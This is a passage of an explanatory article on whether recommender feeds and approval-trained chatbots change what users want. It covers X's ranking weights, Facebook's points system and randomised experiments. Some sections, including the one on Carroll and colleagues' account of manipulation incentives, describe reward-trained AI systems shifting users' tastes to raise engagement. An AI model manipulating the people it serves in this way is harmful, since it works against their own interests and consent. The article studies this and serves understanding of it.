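# How recommender and persuasive AI systems shape preferences, and whether manipulation requires intent

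## What it means for a system to shape preferences

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content or products for each user, such as the feed of a short-video app or the suggestions under an item in an online shop. Many recommenders rank items by predicted engagement, which means measured user activity such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Chatbots trained on users' approval raise a related problem, since an answer can please users without helping them. Researchers in computer science, economics, philosophy and law have asked whether such systems change what people want as well as serving it, and whether such a change counts as manipulation if nobody intended it.

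Suppose a woman installs a video app to watch cooking clips. A year later she mostly watches celebrity gossip, with the occasional recipe. Perhaps she always liked gossip, and the app's recommendations took time to reflect that. Perhaps her taste changed on its own, and the recommendations changed in response. Or perhaps the app changed her taste by showing her gossip until she came to like it.

### Why the viewing log cannot settle it

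A platform records which clips it showed a user and how long she watched each one, but not her taste. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) model this simply in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. At time t, the user has preferences u<sub>t</sub>, a list of numbers for how much she likes each feature a clip might have. A clip x is a list of the same length, and its value to her is the dot product of the two lists, u<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>x. The recommender shows her a slate of clips, s<sub>t</sub>, and she picks one, x<sub>t</sub>, with a probability that depends on both the slate and her preferences. The platform's log contains s<sub>t</sub> and x<sub>t</sub> but not u<sub>t</sub>.

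If the app learned her taste, u stayed where it was and the slates moved towards it. If her taste drifted, u moved first and the slates followed. If the app changed her taste, the slates moved first and changed u. All three histories produce the same record, in which the app offers more gossip and she watches more of it. Knowing whether u or the slates moved first would help, but her preferences show only in her choices, and she chooses from slates that the app has already adjusted. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes the same problem for any recommender that keeps retraining on its own users, and adds that behaviour and preference affect each other.

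It is also unclear what "by itself" should mean for someone who looks at a feed every day. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare her with a person who could see and take in all available content. Since no such person exists, they use a user who receives random recommendations, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. This removes the recommender's choices from the comparison, but the comparison user is still looking at a feed. They also had to test the idea on simulated users, because users' true preferences can be checked only in a simulation.

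A fourth explanation is that her taste never changed and she learned what it was. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model a consumer with fixed tastes β that she does not know. Her enjoyment of a bundle of goods x is α + x′β + ε, where α is a baseline and ε is noise. After each experience, she re-estimates β from everything she has consumed so far, using ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data. Her choices change as her estimate changes.

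The provider still has considerable power in this model, because it decides what she can compare. If gossip always arrives in clips with a comedian she likes, she cannot tell which she is enjoying. Della Lena and colleagues prove that bundles built around already popular combinations slow her learning, and that a provider who knows her errors can choose bundles that produce no surprise on average, so she keeps consuming without correcting those errors. These results concern an idealised consumer with a perfect memory, but they show how an app could mislead her about her tastes without changing them.

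### A sleep campaign that backfired

Randomised experiments improve on logs because chance decides who sees what. But they still measure behaviour, and inferring preferences from behaviour requires further argument. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform ran a week-long campaign in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking software added a small bonus to the scores of these clips for a random tenth of users, and it removed the bonus once a user had received one of the clips.

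Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher, although only about 18% of the treatment group received a reminder. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, and that responses to the reminders corrected this without changing the users' preferences. Alternatively, the clips may have worked as advertising and made people keener on celebrities. To separate the two explanations, they split viewing into the number of videos the app recommends, which should change if the app learned, and the share of those that the user plays, which should change if the user's preferences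 did.

The mix of recommendations shifted towards categories close to celebrity entertainment, while the share that users played rose in almost every category, with no such tilt. Luo and colleagues attribute this broad rise to better selection of clips within each category, which is plausible. A general new fondness for the app looks unlikely because live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change, but they concede that they cannot fully exclude it. They also found that the response seemed largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but this is weaker support than it looks because the estimated differences between the groups are not statistically significant. The claim about taste therefore remains an inference, although the effect on behaviour is solid.

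*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes automated accounts that first watch identical sequences of videos, so that YouTube's software cannot tell them apart. Some then continue to follow a user's choices, while others follow fixed rules. The difference between the two groups measures how much of the viewing came from the user. But bots have no tastes to change, so the method cannot show whether a year of recommendations changes a person's. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes using the randomness already present in how software picks content. If a platform also logged the relative probability of the items it was choosing between, ordinary use would continually produce small experiments.

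### What people do, what they say and what they wish they wanted

A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person does, such as a preference for gossip inferred from the hours a woman spends on it in an app. A stated preference is one a person reports when asked, as when the same woman says in a survey that she would rather see recipes. Both can mislead. People misreport their preferences, and their answers depend on how the question is worded, while their behaviour depends on the options in front of them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that designers have largely abandoned systems that use people's ratings, because ratings predict what users will do less accurately than past behaviour does. That is a good reason if the goal is prediction, but a much weaker one if the goal is to give people what they would endorse.

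A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they may be changed. Someone may enjoy gossip and wish she didn't, which Ashton and Franklin call a guilty pleasure. Someone else may dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. *Meta, YouTube negligence*, a Hindustan Times account of documents behind a trial over social media addiction, reports that teenagers told internal researchers at Meta, which owns Instagram, that they wished they could spend less time on the app but could not stop. A system that infers preferences from behaviour would record those teenagers as satisfied.

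A preference shift is a change over time in what a person wants, not just in what they do. If the woman would now pick gossip over recipes on a different app, with both equally easy to find, her preference has shifted. But her viewing could have changed for other reasons. She may now believe that the app has no good recipes left, a change of belief that one good recipe could reverse. She may open the app in bed and watch whatever plays out of habit, enjoying it no more than she did a year ago. Or she may watch gossip clips to keep up with friends who have started sending them, which is a change in her social network. Researchers do not always distinguish between these changes. Ashton and Franklin complain that the word "preferences" often covers beliefs and moods too, and Carroll and colleagues admit that their own u<sub>t</sub> describes what drives behaviour from moment to moment, which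 may not capture anything long-term.

Even if an experiment proved that an app had shifted a user's preferences, the user might be glad of the change. Someone might join a music service hoping to acquire a taste for opera, for example. Ashton and Franklin use cases like this to argue that knowing the cause of a shift is not enough to determine whether it is welcome. They argue that a recommender would also have to learn its users' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about which preferences to have. They acknowledge that a recommender could shape those too.

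### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

If a woman's brother thinks she should watch less on her phone, he can tell her that she sleeps badly and show her how many hours she spends on it. This is persuasion, because he offers reasons and leaves the decision to her. He can threaten to stop paying her phone bill, which is coercion because it makes refusal too costly. Or he can sulk, nag, exaggerate, or make her feel guilty until she gives in. Most people would call this manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists similar tactics, including guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement).

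In ordinary use, manipulation is influence that is neither honest persuasion nor coercion. This description is too broad, because it also covers dressing up for a job interview, which influences the interviewer without giving much of a reason but which hardly anyone would call manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what else manipulation requires, such as whether it must be hidden, harmful or intended.

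### Three places to look for intent

When people ask whether an app meant to change its users, they may be asking about different parties, including the designer. The designer may want to change users and build the app to do so, or may want more watch time and have no view on how it comes about. In the second case, it is debatable whether a change in users' tastes was part of the aim or a side effect.

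The company is another. It can start with no such aim, learn from its own research what the product does to people, and leave it unchanged. A California jury considered conduct of this kind in March 2026, in a case brought by a young woman who had used social media compulsively since childhood. Duffy's CNN report, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (2026), says the jury found that the companies were negligent in designing their platforms, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn of it. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) instead says the jury concluded that the apps were "deliberately built to be addictive", which describes what the builders wanted rather than what the companies knew. Both companies said they would appeal, and in June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects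 Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

The remaining candidate is the trained system itself. It may be trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. The software shows a clip, receives a score such as the minutes watched, and adjusts its internal settings so that choices that led to high scores come up more often in similar situations. After millions of rounds, it follows a strategy that nobody wrote down. A myopic system counts only the user's next response, while a long-horizon system counts the sum of responses over many steps. In a long-horizon system, a clip that does badly tonight can still raise the total if it makes the viewer easier to please next month.

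In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say a system has an incentive to change a user if the change would raise its reward. This incentive doesn't imply intent, because a system with too little data or training may never act on it. They propose that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One could test for this by altering how the system's actions affect people and seeing whether it adapts to keep its influence. If it does, it becomes reasonable to describe the system as planning. They don't claim that such a system has a mind, and they insist that its designers remain responsible for it.

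Whether an effect was intended can therefore differ from party to party. The people behind the sleep campaign publicly aimed to reduce late-night viewing, though the platform also wanted to experiment with its ranking rule. Managers who saw the night-time figures rise and left the updated recommender running would be closer to the position of the companies in the Californian case. According to Luo and colleagues, the software used new viewing data to revise its estimates of what users like, as it does after every update, and nobody tested whether it had anything resembling a plan.

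## How a feed ranks content by predicted engagement

Most large feeds work in broadly the same way. The software gathers items, predicts how the user will respond to each, ranks them and learns from what the user does next. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest example to follow because it publishes much of its ranking code. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) dates the latest major release to 13 August 2026 and reports that outside researchers had already trained and run the scoring system. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, says the platform uses the same ranking code every day.

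Outsiders cannot verify his claim. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, note that nobody outside a company can confirm that the code it discloses is the code it runs. They audited the 2025 version and found 13 places where the working code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. The August release includes the ranking weights. But X still withholds the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X says spammers would use them to get around the rules.

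### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the August code with the help of AI, follows a single request through the system. When a user opens the For You feed, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts she follows. A component called Phoenix finds the rest by turning the user and each post into lists of numbers and retrieving posts that look promising for her. A post that this step misses can't reach her feed, even if she would have liked it.

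Phoenix then makes about sixty predictions for each candidate post. It estimates the probability that she will like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow or mute its author, or report it, and how many seconds she will spend looking at it. In the notes published with the code, X (2026) describes Phoenix as a transformer based on Grok. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most chatbots.

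The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and then adjusts the total. Posts from strangers keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. If one author has several candidate posts, the first keeps its full score, the second 62.5% and the third 43.75%, and later ones keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. The software can also lift one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place. A final step penalises posts that closely resemble each other.

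Filters remove some posts before and after ranking, such as those that the user has already seen or that look like spam. The rules are looser for accounts the user follows, since mistaking their posts for spam would hide something the user asked to see. The ranker selects 50 posts and the feed shows 35, so the extras can replace any that fail the final checks. The software may then reorder the posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones.

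The app records which posts it showed a user and how she responded. Each record becomes a training example, with the user and the post as the input and her response as the correct answer. Retraining brings the model's predictions closer to those answers, but the records cover only posts the app showed. A model trained this way is myopic, and long-horizon systems require other training methods.

### The weighted sum

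The ranking objective is the quantity that a recommender is built or trained to make as large as possible. For a feed like X's, it starts from this formula:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

P(action) is the predicted probability that this user will take a given action, and Σ means that the software adds the products for all the actions.

In this example with invented numbers, a feed scores two posts by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a like and a reply by a weight for each action, then adding the results. The model gives post 1 a 0.10 probability of a like and a 0.01 probability of a reply. For post 2, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.05. If both weights are 1, post 1 scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and post 2 scores 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, so post 1 ranks first. If the company raises the weight on replies to 10, post 1 scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and post 2 scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54, so post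 2 ranks first even though neither the posts nor the user has changed.

X's actual weights have the same ratio between replies and likes. Social Media Today lists the main ones, as a Business Insider reporter took them from the August code:

| Predicted action | Approximate weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
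| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

With these weights, post 1 scores 0.10 and post 2 scores 0.27. But if the model also predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user will report post 2, that post's score drops by 0.234 to 0.036, and post 1 ranks higher instead.

JOPR explains that the formula multiplies the report weight by the probability that this particular user will report the post, and doesn't count reports or likes the post has already received. Some people were therefore wrong to conclude from the size of the penalty that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are also very rare, so the weight has to be large for a tiny probability to have any effect.

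A platform can use small changes to the weights to favour specific kinds of interaction. If two users follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for their original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. A friend's post with a 0.05 probability of a reply then gets 1.0 from that term instead of 0.25, while a friend's post that the user is unlikely to answer gets almost nothing extra. X in effect favours conversations between friends rather than friends' posts in general.

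### What people choose and what the software learns

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, by Li and Gao (2026), separates the predictions from the weights. The model learns to make the predictions from data, while the platform sets the weights by judging what each response is worth. X's engineers also chose the 75% discount, the penalty for repeated authors, the filters and which sixty things to predict. Nobody chose the internal settings that the model uses to predict whether a particular user is likely to answer a post about football.

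In 2023, X's main ranking model used several thousand features, such as facts about the author or the user's past behaviour, many of which engineers had designed by hand. A blog post from early 2026, *X just open sourced its algorithm*, quotes the company's statement about the newer system: "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Engineers now do much less to specify what the model considers, but they still set and revise the weights on its predictions. The weight on replies was 13.5 in 2023, or 27 times the weight on likes, and is now 10 times the weight on likes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms change their weights frequently.

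People also design the app around the ranking. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap, infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page where a user might have stopped, and notifications bring her back after she has left. These features change the data the ranking uses without changing any of its weights. With autoplay, a user who does nothing is recorded as watching another clip. If the software counts those minutes the same as minutes she chose, it will treat her failure to stop a video as evidence that she liked it.

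### How A/B tests select designs

An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Suppose an engineer adds autoplay to a cooking app because people with dough on their hands can't tap a screen. The company tries it on a small share of users for two weeks, sees watch time rise by 4%, and gives autoplay to everyone. Some of the extra minutes may come from cooks who found autoplay useful and some from people who fell asleep with the app running, but the 4% figure doesn't distinguish between them. If the engineer had instead added autoplay to keep people watching against their better judgement, she would have got the same figure, and the company would have made the same decision.

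This matters more when a company runs many tests. Suppose a team writes twenty versions of a notification and keeps the one that brings back the most users. One version makes people feel guilty for neglecting their friends, although its writer thought it was merely warm. If guilt works best, the team keeps that version. After several rounds, the app may put a lot of pressure on users without anyone having intended it.

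The company still chooses how to measure which version is better, and that choice can defeat the purpose of the feature being tested. The celebrity sleep reminders, for instance, raised both total use and late-night use. A manager who judged them by total use would have called them a success, even though the rise in late-night use was a reason to stop them. A company can track several measures and reject a version that does badly on any of them. Even so, a two-week test will miss harm that takes months to appear and anything the company doesn't measure.

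X's August code includes a way to run such tests. According to JOPR, it assigns each pair of a post and a viewer to one of a hundred groups, so that engineers can withhold a fixed share of posts and compare the results. The published code sets that share to zero, but X may use a different setting.

### When engagement and satisfaction part ways

Engagement is easy to record, and it often does reflect what people want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan examine when it doesn't. They model a user with inconsistent preferences. Part of her impulsively watches the next clip if it is tempting, while another part looks ahead and cares whether the time was well spent. The model's platform tries to make her better off but can see only her engagement.

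A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. A woman's app has ten clips a day that she is glad to have seen. Each of these is worth 1 to her, and the time she spends on any clip is worth 0.5. After the ten good clips, she watches four worthless ones on impulse. Her net benefit from the 14 clips is 10 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3.

The company can change the app in one of two ways. If it finds two more clips that she is glad to see, she watches 16 and comes out ahead by 4. If it makes the feed harder to put down, so that she watches nine worthless clips instead of four, she watches 19 and comes out ahead by only 0.5. Both changes raise engagement, but the second raises it more, so a company that chose between them by watch time would choose the one that benefits her less.

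If the company then raises the number of worthless clips to eleven, she loses 0.5 every time she opens the app. The part of her that looks ahead knows that she won't stop once she has started, so she deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues derive this pattern in their model, where successive changes steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit. Every change before the last would have passed an A/B test. They also show that whether more engagement helps or hurts users depends on how the content changes, so the platform needs evidence other than engagement to tell whether users are glad of the time they spent.

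Smitha Milli and colleagues collected evidence of that kind from real users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the first ten that person would have seen in a chronological feed. Participants then answered questions about the tweets, including whether they wanted to see such tweets and how the tweets made them feel.

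Among political tweets, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the ranked political tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer these tweets to the chronological ones. Across all tweets, however, they slightly preferred the ranked feed.

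Milli and colleagues also list the accounts that gained and lost the most appearances. Elon Musk, who owned the company, appeared 1,236 more times in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, while the next account gained 144. Reuters lost 518 appearances and the New York Times 394. News organisations post all day and so appear often in a chronological feed, which makes their losses weaker evidence about how the ranking treats them.

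The chronological feed also shows only posts from accounts that a user follows, so a direct comparison between the two feeds mixes the effect of engagement ranking with the effect of showing posts from strangers. The participants were volunteers who reported their feelings at one moment, so the audit cannot show lasting changes in attitude. A later experiment on nearly 5,000 X users did find lasting changes, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). X has since replaced the ranking model that Milli and colleagues tested.

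Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about a standard set of 19 values, including humility and hedonism. They compared each person's answers with the posts in two feeds, one from followed accounts and one selected by the algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a person's values than posts that agreed with them. Epstein attributes this to people often responding to posts because they are annoyed, which the software counts as a sign of interest. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the mismatch was greater for people who called themselves Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear.

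This evidence doesn't prove that users would be happier with a feed that matched their values. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers by showing people fewer tweets from the other side. Someone might sensibly want to see a post she dislikes, but a reply count doesn't show whether people replied because the argument was good or because it infuriated them.

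### Facebook's attempt at meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over passive reading and watching. He said the change would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on leaked internal documents showing how the company had turned this aim into a points system. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction for five and a substantial comment for as many as thirty. The documents also suggested a more self-interested motive, which was to reverse a decline in commenting and posting during 2017.

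A formula that rewards comments also rewards whatever makes people comment. Facebook's researchers warned in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards negative messages because those now reached more people. The simple formula doesn't include this last effect, in which the weights changed what publishers and politicians chose to write, and therefore which posts the software could select.

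In 2020, Facebook reduced the role of predicted reshares in ranking posts about civic and health topics. Staff had proposed a broader change, but the Journal reported that, according to an internal account of a meeting with Zuckerberg, he would not accept one that materially lowered the company's measure of meaningful interactions, which had been introduced as a proxy for a good experience.

The company also reduced the weight on the angry-face reaction in stages, from five times a like to zero. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that after the last reduction, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before. This is better evidence than the complaints from political parties, because the company changed one weight and could observe what followed. It also suggests that Facebook could have reduced some of this content earlier with little loss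 of use.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the narrower charge in the memos, that the formula rewarded divisive posts. In 2021 the company said it would rely less on predicted comments and shares when ranking political content.

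If Zuckerberg meant what he announced, the designers were aiming for nearly the opposite of what the researchers later described. Once the company had read the researchers' reports, it knew what the formula was rewarding and had to decide how much of it to keep.

### Surveys and other corrections

Platforms now also survey users. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts the time spent on the video as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. Facebook has asked people whether a post was worth their time. Few users answer, so a company that wants to rank with surveys trains a model to predict what everyone else would have said. The company can then include this prediction in the same weighted sum as its other predictions, for example as the probability that a particular user would say a post was worth her time.

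Predicting satisfaction helps little if a company gives it a small weight and predicted watch time a large one, because a gripping video that people regret watching can still rank high. X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, according to JOPR, but X may use the answers only to monitor satisfaction and not to rank posts. Users can also correct the feed by tapping "not interested", which carries a heavy penalty in X's formula, but only after seeing the unwanted post.

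Li and Gao propose a formula that reduces a post's score unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. In a weighted sum, enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies. They think this favours misinformation, because people tend to like and repost it without much thought. They collected tweets about the 2024 American election and compared those with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with the average tweet from a low-credibility source and 46.4% for a high-credibility one.

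They rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and tested the idea in a simulation. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between the two kinds of source, and sometimes widened it, but the new rule narrowed it without reducing total engagement. However, they treat replies and quotes as products of slow, reflective thought. Facebook made a similar assumption about comments, and Epstein's study suggests that people often respond to posts that anger them. It would take a test on real users to show whether the rule favours better posts or just more provocative ones.

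Epstein and his colleagues have built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the values its user states. They warn that it could end up echoing the user's own tastes. *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms publish both the weights in their ranking formulas and the measures they use for long-term value to users. X has now published its weights. Outsiders would need the measures of long-term value to judge whether a rise in engagement had left X's users better off.

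## What experiments show about changed tastes, views and habits

Outsiders can see from a feed's published weights what it rewards, but they need a randomised experiment to find out how it affects users. Researchers have run such experiments on Netflix, Spotify, Facebook, Instagram, X and a large Chinese video app, and in laboratories with fake recommendations. Most measured what people watched or bought. In a few, researchers asked people about their tastes or political views, and these come closest to measuring a change in what people want.

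### What people watch

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much less people would watch on Netflix if its recommendations were worse. They used the viewing records of about two million American users over 35 days in early 2025. In their model, the appeal of a title to a user on a given day is:

appeal = A · B + β + ε

A is a list of numbers that summarises what she has watched so far, and B describes the title in the same terms. β is a bonus the title gets if it is recommended to her, and ε is noise. To separate A from β, the team used the small random element in Netflix's software, which sometimes causes two users with nearly the same history to see different titles.

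The researchers could then swap a different recommender into their model and estimate how often people would watch anything on a given day. The figure fell by 16% if Netflix picked titles at random, by 12% if it showed everyone the most popular ones, and by 4% if it used the kind of method it had around 2015. These are estimates, because nobody used those versions of Netflix, but the team also ran a five-week experiment in which eight groups of about a million users each saw more of one kind of title, such as films or unscripted shows. The model predicted fairly well how viewing would move between titles, with a correlation of 0.86 between its predictions and the results.

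Showing a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that she watches it, but this effect accounts for only about 7% of the difference in viewing between users who are recommended a title and average users who aren't. About 51% of the difference exists because the software recommends the title to people who were already more likely to watch it, and 42% because those people also respond more strongly to seeing it.

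The model can't show whether the software finds people's tastes or creates them, although the result looks like finding. It recalculates A from whatever a user has watched, including anything she watched only because it was at the top of the homepage. Zielnicki and colleagues say that separating acquired tastes from existing ones was not their main interest, and they decline to say whether users are better off. Five of the six worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it.

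The sleep-reminder campaign shows that a small change in what an app recommends can affect what people watch. The campaign altered at most one in 400 of the videos that the app offered a user in a day. Luo and colleagues estimate that night-time use nearly doubled that week among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign. They think the ranking had stayed inaccurate because the app rarely showed celebrity clips to people with a low predicted interest in them, and so collected almost no data that could correct those predictions.

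Over the next eight weeks, however, games' share of recommendations rose 3.9% and anime's rose 2.5%, while the share for celebrity entertainment, the category the campaign had promoted, rose only 0.6% and that for books fell 2.4%. Luo and colleagues note that most of the gains went to categories that celebrity fans had tended to see before the experiment, which fits their account. But if the app had simply detected a hidden liking for celebrities, celebrity entertainment would probably have gained the most.

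### How variety can rise while demand concentrates

A recommender can make each person's consumption more varied while making different people's consumption more alike, which researchers call the diversity paradox. Suppose four friends each listen to a different local band. An app then recommends the same famous singer to all four, and each friend splits her listening time equally between the singer and her band. Each friend now listens to two acts instead of one, but the singer gets half of all the listening, and each band's share drops from a quarter to an eighth.

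A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares, which equals 1 if everyone consumes the same thing. Among the four friends, it rises from 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 to 0.5² + 4 × 0.125² ≈ 0.31.

In a randomised experiment with more than a million users of a North American retailer's website, Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found that "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations concentrated total sales on fewer products. This could happen even when individual shoppers bought a wider range, because they often explored the same products.

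Holtz and colleagues (2020) gave some Spotify listeners podcast recommendations based on their music history, and gave others a list of podcasts popular with people like them. The personalised recommendations made each listener's podcasts about 12% less varied, but made podcast listening across the whole group about 6% more varied.

The choice of comparison explains at least part of the difference. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with no recommendations, whereas Holtz and colleagues compared recommendations with a list of hits, which concentrates demand by design. The Netflix estimates depend on the comparison too. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that replacing Netflix's present system with a list of the most popular titles would raise the concentration index by 42.5%, and returning to the older personalised method would raise it by 37.5%, but switching to random recommendations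 would lower it by only 2.5%.

These comparisons provide little evidence about what happens to the same person over several years. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. They varied the share of choices that simulated users took from the recommender. At the end, users who relied on it heavily generally had more evenly spread consumption than those who didn't, while total demand on Amazon was more concentrated. But within each simulation, the average user's consumption became less even month by month. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in individual variety is illusory.

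That conclusion seems too strong. They report the same decline at every share they tried, from zero to one. At zero, nobody follows a recommendation, so something other than the recommender must be producing much of the decline. One likely cause is their rule for unaided choices, which fills 40% of a simulated user's options with the things she has chosen most often. Their measure also covers only how evenly her choices are spread over items she has already consumed, so it can show a loss of variety when she goes back to an old favourite.

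### Predicted ratings and people's own

In 2013, Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang published three laboratory experiments testing whether people like something more because software predicted that they would. In the first two, participants watched a television programme and rated it. Some also saw a rating that was presented as a recommender's prediction for them but that the researchers had chosen. These participants rated the programme higher when that number was high and lower when it was low. In the third experiment, which used jokes, the researchers raised or lowered real predictions by various amounts, and participants' ratings shifted in proportion.

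Psychologists call this anchoring. People's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, sometimes even when they know it is irrelevant. The participants may therefore have enjoyed the programme more, or they may only have written down a higher number. In 2018, Adomavicius and colleagues reported further experiments that asked people how much they would pay for songs. Randomly assigned ratings changed the amounts people gave, and predicted ratings with deliberate errors still did so when participants had to listen to a sample first. These results are harder to dismiss as a change only in what people wrote down, though anchoring can affect prices too.

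Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, without showing participants a number. Thirty people heard ten-second excerpts of songs they had already rated. Before each excerpt, a recommender predicted, with equal probability, that they would like or dislike it. A prediction of dislike lowered their ratings of songs they had liked by 0.78 points on a scale from 1 to 9, and a prediction of liking raised their ratings of songs they had disliked by 0.55 points.

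The participants used three recommenders, which were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, and worked out which ones to trust within the first ten songs. But the main analysis found no sign that more accurate recommenders influenced the ratings more. Only a further analysis, which adjusted for differences between songs, found that negative predictions had a larger effect when they came from the accurate recommender. That finding needs repeating, because the study had thirty participants and the data could be analysed in several ways.

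In Cheung and colleagues' experiment, people gave their ratings as soon as the music stopped. The result doesn't show that someone who heard a song after a bad prediction would still like it less a week later, or would skip it if it came on the radio. The participants also knew they were in an experiment and may have given the answers they thought were expected.

Even if a prediction changed only the rating a person reports, and not their taste, it would affect a recommender that learns from ratings. Suppose the software predicts 4.5 stars for a film that a woman would otherwise have rated 3, and the prediction raises her rating to 3.5. The software records an error of one star instead of one and a half, so it appears more accurate than it is. It is then trained on a rating that its own prediction influenced.

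### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested whether social media is habit-forming by paying people to use less of it. They recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users in 2020 and offered a random group money to cut down on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for three weeks. Use of these apps fell by about 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still about 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This lasting drop suggests that using the apps today affects how much people want to use them tomorrow.

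Allcott and colleagues also gave some participants a tool for limiting their own future use, with no payment attached. People chose to set limits, and their use fell by about 16% over twelve weeks. Many of them evidently wanted to use these apps less than they did, much like the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The team fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The experiment directly showed that the effect persisted after the payments ended, but the 31% estimate also depends on the model.

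This experiment varied how much people earned for staying off their apps but did not change the feeds, so the habit could come from the ranking, from friends' messages or from having a phone within reach all day.

Habit might also explain part of the lasting effect of the sleep reminders. Luo and colleagues argue against this because a habit should preserve people's old viewing patterns, and the mix of videos they watched changed. But watching late at night could have become a habit regardless of which videos people watched.

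### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment on political views, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited active American X users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023 and paid each participant to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed both surveys. About 85% said they had stuck to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

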